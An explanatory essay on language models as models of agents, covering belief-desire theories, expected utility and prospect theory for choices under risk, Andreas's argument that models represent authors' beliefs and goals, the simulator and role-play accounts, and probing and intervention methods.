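# Language models as models of agents: beliefs, desires and the prediction of choices under risk

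## Beliefs, desires and choice under risk: the concepts needed

A language model is a computer system that, given some text, assigns probabilities to what comes next. People use chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make decisions or get advice, often when the outcome is uncertain. Philosophers explain what people do by what they believe and want, while economists and psychologists use formulas to predict which gambles people will accept. Researchers now apply both kinds of theory to language models, but how well theories developed for people apply to these systems is an open question.

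Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it would take a 1% chance of $10 million or a sure $30,000. The gamble pays $100,000 on average, more than three times the sure amount, though someone with debts might sensibly prefer the $30,000. To predict the chatbot's answer, we would want to know whether it treats the 1% as accurate and how much more weight it gives to $10 million than to $30,000. We would also want to know whether it is giving its own preference or answering as it expects a typical person would, and whether it would give the same answer if the offer were reworded.

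Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a model can simulate another agent's choices, whether its own choices are coherent (consistent with one set of beliefs and one ranking of outcomes), and whether a measurement in one setting predicts what the model does in another. For example, a model could imitate a cautious pensioner very well and still have no steady attitude to risk of its own.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

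*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Given a sequence of tokens x₁ to xᵢ₋₁, which are words or pieces of words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token xᵢ. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

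A model with only this training is a base model, and it has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Given the offer of $10 million, it might continue with an answer, a second survey question, or a forum user's remarks about lotteries, depending on what sort of document the offer resembles. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), and often also on people's judgments of which responses are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) examine models from different stages separately, reasoning that post-training could weaken or strengthen a tendency such as caution about risk, or create a new one.

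Some post-training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report describes these models as generating and comparing several possibilities before settling on one. A conversational model, which lacks that training, usually answers immediately. When offered a gamble, a reasoning model can write out 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 before it chooses.

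With either kind, the answer is usually sampled at random from the model's probabilities. If a model gives a 70% probability to the sure $30,000 and 30% to the gamble, repeated runs will yield both answers, so a good prediction gives the frequency of each.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In everyday life, we predict what people will do from what they believe and what they want. A belief represents how the world is, while a desire ranks or weights possible outcomes and so directs action. Donald Davidson gave this idea its classic philosophical form in 1963. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains his account, someone acts for a reason when they have a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and believe that their act is of that kind. For example, a woman raises her arm because she wants to signal for a cab and believes that raising her arm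 will do it.

Knowing only what someone believes, or only what they desire, is not enough to predict what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. Similarly, the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out, in a passage that George Bealer quotes, that the desire for money leads people only to acts that they believe will get them money. This was a serious problem for behaviourists, who hoped to define each mental state by the behaviour it produces, because any such definition of a belief has to mention desires, and vice versa.

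The same problem arises in interpreting a chatbot's choices, because a single choice can fit different combinations of beliefs and desires. A chatbot that takes the $30,000 may believe the stated 1% chance and be averse to risk. Or it may care only about the average payoff but believe the real chance is 0.2%, which would make the gamble worth only $20,000 on average. Experimenters get around this by stating the probabilities and varying the offers, but they then have to assume that the chooser believes the stated probabilities.

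Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. The definition above is close to the theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held. On that theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to judgments of what is good, or to attention that keeps returning to the thing desired. Choice experiments bear most directly on the first theory because they measure what a chooser does rather than what it feels.

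The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that a theory of agents needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. In his planning theory (Bratman 1987), an intention is a commitment to act, not just the strongest desire of the moment. People need such commitments because deliberation takes time, and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives the example of an intention to fly home on Sunday evening, which raises the problem of how to get to the airport. Intentions also limit the solutions. He has arranged to meet a friend that afternoon, which rules out an afternoon limousine and leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting. He uses his ordinary desires and beliefs about speed, convenience and cost only to choose between these two.

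Intentions should therefore meet three requirements. They should be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs. Someone who intends an end should decide on the means in time. Intentions should also be stable, meaning that people do not reopen them without cause. So it can be reasonable for people to carry out a plan they would have dropped if they had reconsidered it, since reconsidering takes time and effort and may upset other plans.

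Together, these concepts make up the belief-desire-intention model. An agent has beliefs about the state of the world, which one can write as a probability distribution over possible states, and desires, which one can write as a weighting of possible future states. It forms intentions from its beliefs and desires, acts on them, and updates its beliefs when it observes the results. Andreas uses this model to describe the people who wrote a language model's training text. Intention adds little to the analysis of a single choice between two gambles, and the theories of choice that follow leave it out and represent belief and desire numerically.

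### Expected value and expected utility

A smaller gamble is easier to work with: a 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. Its expected value is the average payoff, with each payoff weighted by its probability:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. Someone who chooses by expected value will take the gamble over any sure amount below $50 and turn it down for any sure amount above $50.

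Scholars once regarded this as the rational way to choose, but people plainly do not choose that way, as Pachur (2018) recounts in *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention*. The famous counterexample is the St. Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Every possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay a large sum to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed replacing amounts of money with their utility, meaning how much each amount is worth to the chooser:

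EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If each extra dollar is worth less to the chooser than the one before, u is concave (its graph bends downwards) and the chooser is risk averse. A risk-averse chooser prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, and sometimes to one with a somewhat higher expected value. The usual measure of risk aversion is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser values as much as the gamble. For a risk-averse chooser, it is lower than the gamble's expected value.

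If u(x) = √x, the utility of $100 is 10 and the utility of nothing is 0, so a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount with the same utility, $25, which is half the gamble's expected value of $50.

That calculation assumes that the chooser starts with nothing, but in the classical theory utility depends on a person's total wealth. For someone with $10,000 in the bank and the same square-root utility, the gamble's two outcomes have utilities of √10,100 and √10,000, and its certainty equivalent is about $49.94. On this theory, a moderately well-off person should value a $100 gamble at almost exactly its expected value. The curvature of utility for wealth therefore does not easily explain why some people turn down $40 gambles of this kind for much smaller sure amounts.

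### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, criticised expected utility as a description of how people choose and offered a replacement. The version that most researchers fit to data comes from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) and differs from expected utility in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually their current position, rather than as levels of total wealth. They also multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability.

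The value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

The exponent α governs curvature. Below 1, it means that each further dollar counts for less, in losses as well as gains. The number λ is loss aversion: at λ = 1 a loss weighs as much as an equal gain, and at λ = 2 it weighs twice as much. The probability weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ = 1, the weight equals p. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and moderate and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students, who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts on a computer. The median estimates were 0.88 for α, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 for γ with gains (0.69 with losses). With γ at 0.61, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 0.13, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 95% chance 0.79.

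A gamble that pays a prize x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has the value w(p) × v(x). The $100 gamble's value is 0.42 × 100^0.88, or about 24.2, which is also the value of a sure $37 or so. The students' median certainty equivalent was $36. When a gamble has several prizes, the weight on each depends on its rank and equals w(chance of doing at least this well) minus w(chance of doing better). Tversky and Kahneman adopted this cumulative form partly because the 1979 formula could give a gamble a higher value than another that was plainly better.

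Curvature and weighting together produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. When the chance of a gain was 50% or more, 88% of the students' choices were risk averse. When a loss was that likely, 87% were risk seeking, as people gambled to escape a sure loss. At chances of 10% or less, these preferences reversed. For gains, 78% of choices were risk seeking, as in buying a lottery ticket, and for losses, 80% were risk averse, as in buying insurance. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

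### Which offers tell the theories apart

The three certainty equivalents for the $100 gamble are $50, $25 and $37. Offering a sure $20 or $60 doesn't distinguish the three choosers, because they all gamble at $20 and all take the money at $60. At $30 only the square-root chooser takes the money, and at $45 only the chooser who follows expected value still gambles, so the choices at these two amounts together identify the chooser.

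They are not enough to pick out expected utility theory in general, since the square root is only one possible utility function. An expected-utility chooser with u(x) = x^0.70 also values this gamble at $37 and would give the same answers as the prospect-theory chooser at every offer. Changing the probability separates them:

| Chance of $100 | Expected value | Expected utility, u(x) = x^0.70 | Prospect theory, 1992 estimates | Median student, 1992 |
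|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $1.40 | $10 | $14 |
| 50% | $50 | $37 | $37 | $36 |
| 95% | $95 | $93 | $77 | $78 |

The expected-utility chooser is cautious at every probability. The students were cautious at 50% and 95% but valued the 5% chance at nearly three times its average payoff. No concave utility function applied to these gains alone gives both results. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their parameters from these same students, so the close match in the last two columns is not an independent test.

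The theories' predictions differ even more for the 1% chance of $10 million. Its certainty equivalent is $100,000 by expected value, about $1,000 with square-root utility, about $14,000 with the exponent of 0.70, and roughly $370,000 with the 1992 prospect-theory estimates. Both expected-utility choosers therefore take the $30,000, while the prospect-theory chooser gambles. The $370,000 figure is not very reliable, however. Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but they warn that people may greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. The largest prize in their gambles was also only $400.

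Real choosers are inconsistent as well, so researchers usually add a rule for noise. In the one that Wang and colleagues use, the probability of choosing the risky option R over the safe option S is

P(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(R) − U(S)))).

When the two options have equal utility, the chance of picking either is 50%. As the gap in utility grows, the better option is chosen more often, and a larger β makes the choice more sensitive to the gap. A noisy prospect-theory chooser offered $36 or the $100 gamble would therefore pick each about half the time, so a single answer to that question would provide almost no evidence about which theory is right.

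### Describing choices and prescribing them

Expected utility theory has been used both as a normative theory of how people should choose and as a descriptive theory of how they do choose. The normative use is supported by a theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The theory has described people's actual choices poorly. Prospect theory is only descriptive, so a person makes no mistake by departing from it, and may well make one by choosing as it predicts.

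Tversky and Kahneman tested one of the consistency conditions, called independence, on 156 money managers, with payoffs that depended on how the Dow Jones index closed the next day:

| Option | Change under 30 points | Change of 30 to 35 | Change over 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, A | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| First choice, B | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 |
| Second choice, A | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
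| Second choice, B | $0 | $0 | $75,000 |

Within each choice, A and B pay the same if the change is under 30 points, so that outcome adds the same amount to both expected utilities and doesn't affect which is larger. The remaining outcomes are identical in the two choices, so anyone who maximizes expected utility and prefers A in the first should also prefer A in the second. But 68% chose A in the first and 77% chose B in the second, and 53% switched from A to B, which is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. They did so because A is a sure thing in the first choice, and people are reluctant to give up a sure thing.

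The money managers were given no probabilities, so they faced ambiguity. Economists speak of risk when the chooser knows the probabilities, as with a fair die, and of ambiguity when the chooser does not. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with red and green in unknown proportions. If someone prefers the known urn both when red wins and when green wins, no set of probabilities explains both preferences, because each colour in the unknown urn would have to be less likely than 50%. But Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people often prefer a bet with vague odds on a subject they know well to a bet with matched, exact odds on a chance event.

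The offer of a 1% chance of $10 million involves risk, while deciding whether to lend to a friend's new restaurant involves ambiguity. A chatbot's record on gambles with stated odds may therefore be a poor guide to its advice on the loan.

### What people do, as a benchmark

Judging whether a model's choices are humanlike requires figures for humans, and these are less settled than the classic estimates suggest. When the 1992 students valued the same gamble in two sessions, their answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. Its average parameters put the $100 gamble at about $35, close to the 1992 figure but for a different reason. In the 1992 estimates, most of the caution at 50% comes from the weighting function. The pooled weighting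 function leaves a 50% chance almost unchanged, but the average exponent for gains is 0.67, which bends the value function far more than the 1992 exponent of 0.88 does.

Imai and colleagues found that the way experimenters elicited choices predicted the reported parameters better than any other study characteristic they coded. For example, estimated utility is less curved when people work down a list of options than when they face one pair at a time. Prospect theory does not explain this difference. A fair comparison between a language model and people therefore needs to give both the same kind of task.

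The classic benchmark for loss aversion is the 1992 estimate of λ, 2.25. In the same experiment, the median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain was about $202. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, found a mean λ of 1.955 across 607 estimates from 150 articles, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, compare language models with both figures. Two earlier meta-analyses found lower values, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). One, of consumers' brand choices, gave 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, and the other, of 17 studies of financial lotteries, gave 1.31. A language model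 with a λ of 1.3 would therefore seem far less loss averse than people when compared with the 1992 benchmark, but typical when compared with the lowest of these estimates.

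## Andreas's argument that a language model is a model of agents

A language model might choose between gambles much as people do simply because it learned from text that people wrote. Andreas argues more specifically that a model that predicts a text well infers something about its writer, including what the writer believes and wants, and that this inference shapes what the model writes next. If he is right, a model's answer to a question about a gamble depends on who seems to be answering.

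Andreas was responding to critics who had argued that a language model could not learn how people use language to pursue goals, because it is trained only on text, without access to the mental states of the people who wrote it. The errors models made at the time seemed to support them. When he gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 the opening "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", it repeated the sentence and then added that the mother always used to make the dish for the narrator. The output is grammatical, but nobody with consistent beliefs would write it.

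The same model did better with a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist in the story, the model generated a continuation in which Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the continuation was that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first but is wrong, which distinguished Pat's belief from the truth.

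### The two claims

Andreas makes two claims, which he labels C1 and C2:

- C1: While predicting the next word, current models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of what the text's author believes, desires and intends, and of what other agents mentioned in the text believe, desire and intend.
- C2: Once a model has formed these representations, they help to cause its predictions. They are therefore related to the text it generates as a person's beliefs, desires and intentions are related to what that person says.

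C1 is a claim about what sometimes happens, so a single blunder like the grilled cheese story does not refute it. The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers usually test C1 with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. But *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) points out that a probe may find information the model never uses. To support C2, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes to match.

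Andreas uses "belief" to mean a part of the model's internal state that carries a lot of information about what an agent has observed, and "desire" to mean a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. He says that when a model simulates an agent, it has beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's planning or mapping software has them.

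### From authors to predictions

The argument has three premises:

1. Each text has an author whose beliefs and goals are fairly consistent, at least while writing it.
2. Those beliefs and goals affect the whole text, so a model predicts the later parts better if it infers them from the earlier parts.
3. Training rewards better prediction, so it tends to produce models that represent the author's beliefs and goals.

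Andreas expresses the premise about authors as a simple model of where text comes from, in which "~" means "is drawn at random from":

(B, D) ~ p_agent

I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

An agent drawn from a population has beliefs B and desires D, and its intention I to communicate something leads it to produce an utterance U. The training data contain only the utterances, so a model has to infer the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions from them.

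Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, build on this idea and write prediction as an average over possible authors:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the text so far, u is what comes next, and z is the author's hidden state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The formula weights what each possible author would write next by how likely that author is, given the text so far.

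A small example shows how this works. Suppose that 70% of the people who post on a money forum are savers and 30% are gamblers. Savers mention buying lottery tickets in 10% of their posts, and gamblers in 60%. If someone offers them a 1% chance of $10 million or a sure $30,000, 10% of savers and 80% of gamblers write that they would take the gamble, whether or not they have mentioned lottery tickets. For a post that has revealed nothing about its author, the best prediction is

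P(gamble) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.

If the post has already mentioned buying lottery tickets, Bayes' rule gives the probability that its author is a gambler:

P(gambler | tickets) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72.

The prediction then becomes

P(gamble | tickets) = 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.1 ≈ 0.60.

A model that ignored the author would keep predicting 31%, and training would penalise it. But the 60% reflects uncertainty about which kind of author is writing, and does not describe either kind.

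That uncertainty shrinks as the model generates text. If the program happens to pick "gamble", the probability that the author is a gambler rises from 72% to about 95%, so the text that follows will probably sound like a gambler's. Andreas stresses that a model, unlike a human writer, isn't committed to any beliefs before it starts a sentence. Each word it samples narrows down who the author could be. In his example, a model that has just written that rutabagas are sentient must go on to predict what else a person with that belief would say.

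A model could also get the 60% right without representing authors, by learning that lottery tickets tend to precede "gamble". But representing the author requires fewer associations. If 100 cues reveal the type of author and the type affects 100 later choices of words, a model needs 10,000 associations to link every cue directly to every choice, but only 200 to link each cue and each choice to the type. This makes it plausible that training leads models to represent authors, but whether it does has to be tested empirically.

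### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas first tested his claims on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each type writes about a third of the articles, and each article has one author, who lists statements they believe.

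Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network on them. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, called its hidden state. In this network the hidden state had 512 dimensions. The articles were not labeled by author.

The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the articles the network generated mostly kept to one author's point of view. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy. This may be close to the highest accuracy possible, because O-type authors will sometimes list five statements from the same set by chance. If the sets are equally large and do not overlap, even a perfect reader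 would misjudge about 2% of articles.

To test C2, he set the network's initial hidden state to the average state from A-type articles. The network then generated A-type statements 89% of the time and O-type statements otherwise. So changing the representation of the author changed the text as expected, although nobody had trained the network to respond to such a change.

The experiment shows that a network can learn about authors from unlabelled text when the authors are coherent by design, as the argument assumes. It doesn't show how often this happens with real text, whose authors don't fall into three types. The artificial authors list their beliefs but have no goals, so the experiment provides no evidence about desires.

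### Three case studies

For evidence from real text, Andreas cited three studies, one each on intentions, beliefs and desires. The results date from 2017 to 2022, and the models were far weaker than today's.

Andreas's example of an intention is a reviewer's intention to praise or criticise a product. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, without showing it the star ratings. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly using that unit alone, and 92.9% using all 4,096. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network mostly wrote reviews with the matching sentiment, though some of the negative ones included praise.

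This is good evidence that the network represented sentiment and used it. It is less clear whether the network represented an intention. In an honest review, the tone of the text matches the attitude the author means to express, so a unit that tracks tone will also seem to track intention. Sarcastic reviews would help to separate tone from intention. Andreas calls this a relatively low-level intention, and notes that some of the generated reviews contained serious grammatical errors. The study also doesn't address how authors choose what to communicate based on their beliefs and goals.

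Andreas's evidence about beliefs comes from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which studied two models, BART and T5. If a chest in a story contains only a key and you pick up the key, the chest is then empty, even if this is never stated. Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes to read such facts from the models' representations of the words for each object. They used text adventure games and instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers.

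In the adventure games, the main probe of T5 got every fact about an object right for 96.9% of objects, which is the source of the "up to 97%" that Andreas cites. Guessing each object's most common state, without using a language model, was right for 81.8%. The difference was much larger for complete situations, where the probe got every fact right 53.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for guessing. The probe did worse on the beakers, recovering only 14.3% of complete situations.

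Li and colleagues then tested whether the models used this information. They gave each model a text in which someone empties the first beaker, then replaced the model's representation of the second beaker with one from a text in which the second beaker was empty. A model that uses these representations should stop writing instructions to pour from the second beaker. The edit raised the share of instructions consistent with an empty second beaker from 40.8% to 84.5% for T5 and from 21.6% to 64.8% for BART. Andreas later wrote that the models never gave instructions to pour out a beaker edited to be empty. The original results are weaker than that, but the edit still had a large effect.

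It is unclear whether these are beliefs or just facts about the situation in the text. The probes could distinguish facts that the text left open from facts that it ruled out, as one would expect of a player who has not explored every room. But nobody in these texts is mistaken about anything, so a record of the situation and a record of someone's beliefs about it would look the same. Later experiments separate the two by giving characters false beliefs. Andreas also mentions evidence that the models of the time handled negation badly and lost track of what words referred to when the text contained distractions, and he accepts that a purely syntactic explanation of the results remains possible.

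### Does a truthful prompt create a desire for truth?

The case study about desires uses *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave true answers to 37% of the questions, but the largest to only 20%. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. A larger model is better at predicting what people write, and people often write that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

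The model may give such answers because it cannot tell true answers from false ones, or because it can but predicts an author who repeats the myth. If the second explanation is right, text that suggests a truthful author should produce more true answers. Lin and colleagues tried this with a "helpful" prompt that introduced answers by a Professor Smith, who was told to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. A "harmful" prompt contained sample answers from a conspiracy theorist. Neither prompt gave the answers to the test questions.

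Andreas reports that true answers rose from about 38% with the default prompt to 58% with the helpful one, and fell below 20% with the harmful one. He treats this as evidence for both C1 and C2. In the detailed results of Lin and colleagues, however, the default figure for the largest GPT-3 is 20.4%, which makes the effect look even bigger. The same results also give reason for doubt:

| Prompt | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
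|---|---|---|---|
| Default (ordinary trivia questions) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Online chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Helpful (Professor Smith) | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful (conspiracy theories) | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Lin and colleagues count "I have no comment" as true, since it asserts nothing false. With the helpful prompt, true answers rose by 38 percentage points, but answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3. GPT-3 gave more true and informative answers with no prompt than with the helpful one. So most of the improvement came from saying less, as Professor Smith's instructions recommend.

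If GPT-3 had simply declined a third of the questions at random, though, the share of true and informative answers would have fallen from 18% to about 12%. The actual share was higher, so GPT-3 either mostly declined questions it would have got wrong or gave correct answers to some it had previously got wrong. A careful author would produce either pattern. But the chat prompt, which contains nothing about truthfulness, also more than doubled the share of true answers, so a change of style could account for much of the effect.

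The harmful prompt makes a cleaner comparison because it left the share of informative answers almost unchanged. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 18.2% to 10.9%, even though the questions differed from the examples in the prompt. This suggests that GPT-3 generalised from a few answers to a kind of author. But a conspiracy theorist may want to tell the truth and be wrong about what it is, so the harmful prompt may have changed the beliefs that GPT-3 simulated rather than the desires.

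The case for desires is the weakest of the three. In the other two studies, researchers found a representation inside the model and changed it. In the study of desires, researchers changed only the prompt and read the answers, so they did not identify any internal state that could count as a desire. A better test would keep the author's knowledge and tone the same and vary only the goal, such as by comparing a salesman and a product tester who know the same facts about a car. Researchers would then look for an internal state that differs between the salesman's text and the tester's, and check whether changing it changes what the model writes.

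### How well the premises hold

Much text does not have a single author with a single purpose. A news page may combine a journalist's article, an editor's headline, an advertisement and comments. Andreas acknowledges that his account simplifies where text comes from, since some text has no particular communicative purpose and some is generated automatically. In fiction, an author may want a character to fail, so to predict what happens to an ambitious villain, a model needs to represent both what the villain wants and what sort of story the author is telling.

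The formula that averages over hidden states still works in these cases, because z can be anything that helps to explain the text, such as the format of a table or the conventions of a genre. But because z does not have to be an agent, the formula supports C1 only for texts in which someone's beliefs and goals are good predictors of what comes next.

The premise that good prediction requires inferring the author also has a limit, because a model benefits from telling two authors apart only if they write differently. A delighted customer and a seller posing as one have different beliefs and desires, but if their reviews are indistinguishable, training on reviews will not teach a model to separate them. This is the problem of telling beliefs from desires by observing behaviour, when the only behaviour available is text.

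Kang and colleagues make the related point that training text records what people say, including what they say they have done or will do, but does not directly record their actions. People often don't do what they say they will. A model that perfectly predicted how forum users answer a question about $10 million could still be wrong about what they would do with a real offer.

Andreas gives three reasons why training may fail to produce a good representation of an author's state, even when the text reveals it. Learning hidden variables without labels is difficult, and he notes that in the related problem of learning grammar, even tens of labelled examples help a great deal. The models of 2022 could take in only a few thousand tokens at a time, far too few to hold everything a person believes and wants. A network that does a fixed amount of computation for each token cannot in general match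 a planning algorithm, which may have to search through many possible actions. Writing out intermediate steps eases this last problem, and reasoning models now do this routinely.

More recent evidence suggests that base models predict well across many kinds of authors. Kang and colleagues had base models continue online conversations and compared the results with what people had written, using a score where 1 means the two sets of text are indistinguishable. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit discussions and on two collections of people's messages to chatbots. This supports the idea of a model as a mixture of authors, but we can't tell from a good match how the model produces its output.

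The same researchers report that models have trouble simulating ignorance. When a model plays a child who has never learned some fact, its answers tend to reveal the fact anyway, because the model has learned it. Base models can reproduce many typical human mistakes, though usually less often than people make them. For C1, this means that a model may represent an author's beliefs but mix in information that the author would not have.

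### What Andreas denies

Andreas denies that language models are agents, although readers could easily take his paper's title, which calls them "agent models", to mean that they are. He says the network trained on the encyclopedia is clearly not an agent with intentions to communicate, because it doesn't keep to one set of beliefs from one sample to the next. It is not an A-type author, although the right hidden state can make it write like one.

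Andreas argues that when a model is trained on text by people who disagree with one another, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any particular proposition. Only the agents it simulates in a given context have beliefs. He was responding to researchers who had tried to measure the beliefs of whole models and make those beliefs more consistent. In his view, a base model that affirms a claim in one context and denies it in another may be working correctly, because it is predicting text by different authors.

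The same reasoning applies to attitudes to risk. In the forum example, a good model predicts the gamble 31% of the time in one context and 60% in another. The percentages differ because the contexts give different evidence about who is writing, while the model's predictions for savers and for gamblers stay the same. The difference need not reflect unstable preferences in the model, so inconsistent choices by a base model are weak evidence against C1. Consistent choices would not show that the model has preferences of its own either, since the prompts might all have suggested the same author.

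### Simulators and role-play

Other writers reached similar conclusions. In September 2022, a few months before Andreas's paper appeared at a conference on language processing, janus published the essay *Simulators*. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained model, from simulacra, which are the characters and other things the model simulates. Janus compares the model to a law of physics, which governs rocks and people with opposing goals but has no goals of its own. The essay also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had earlier compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

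Janus argues that no single utility function describes the training text well, because the people who wrote it wanted incompatible things and were often irrational. A model that predicts such people accurately will reproduce their irrational choices, so improving its predictions does not necessarily make the characters it simulates better at maximising utility. Janus also rejects the suggestion that the model is an agent whose one goal is to predict text well. Such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, but GPT's training never rewards it for the consequences of what it writes.

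Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots, which they describe as playing a role that is not fully settled in advance. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot "thinks of" an object and the user has to guess it. A person would choose an object at the start, but a chatbot only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks several times what the object was, the chatbot may name a different one each time. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that, in the same way, many characters are consistent with what a chatbot has said at any point in a conversation, and the model has not committed to any one of them.

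They also go further than Andreas, holding that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, not even simulated ones, although a character can appear to have them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) draws on all three accounts to explain the behaviour of AI assistants.

The accounts differ most on what is inside a model. Shanahan and colleagues offer a way of describing behaviour and take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. Andreas argues that a model does represent agents internally, so experiments could count against him. Probes might find nothing that tracks what an author or character believes, as opposed to what is true, or changing what they find might make no difference to what the model writes.

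## Evidence that models represent the beliefs and goals of others

Stories in which a character is mistaken can show whether a model represents what the character believes or just what is true. If Anna believes a red cup is blue, a model that represents only the facts will answer "red" even when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is. Researchers have used such stories to look inside far larger models than the ones Andreas discussed, and have also looked for representations of what a user wants.

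### Reading information and showing that a model uses it

A modern language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, using the tokens that came before. A probe uses the list from one layer to predict a property of the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular.

Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a representation: an internal state must carry information about something, which a probe can show, and the model must use that information, which only an intervention on the state can show. For example, if researchers erase the information that a subject is singular and the model starts to write "are" where it used to write "is", the model was relying on that information. A representation must also be able to be wrong. When a model mistakenly writes a plural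 verb for a singular subject, the probe should read "plural", and switching the state to "singular" should correct the verb.

If an ability disappears when researchers remove a component of a model, the model probably needed that component for the ability. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a pattern to its internal activity to push its output one way. Steering is less conclusive, because a hard enough push might produce behaviour that the model's normal processing never would.

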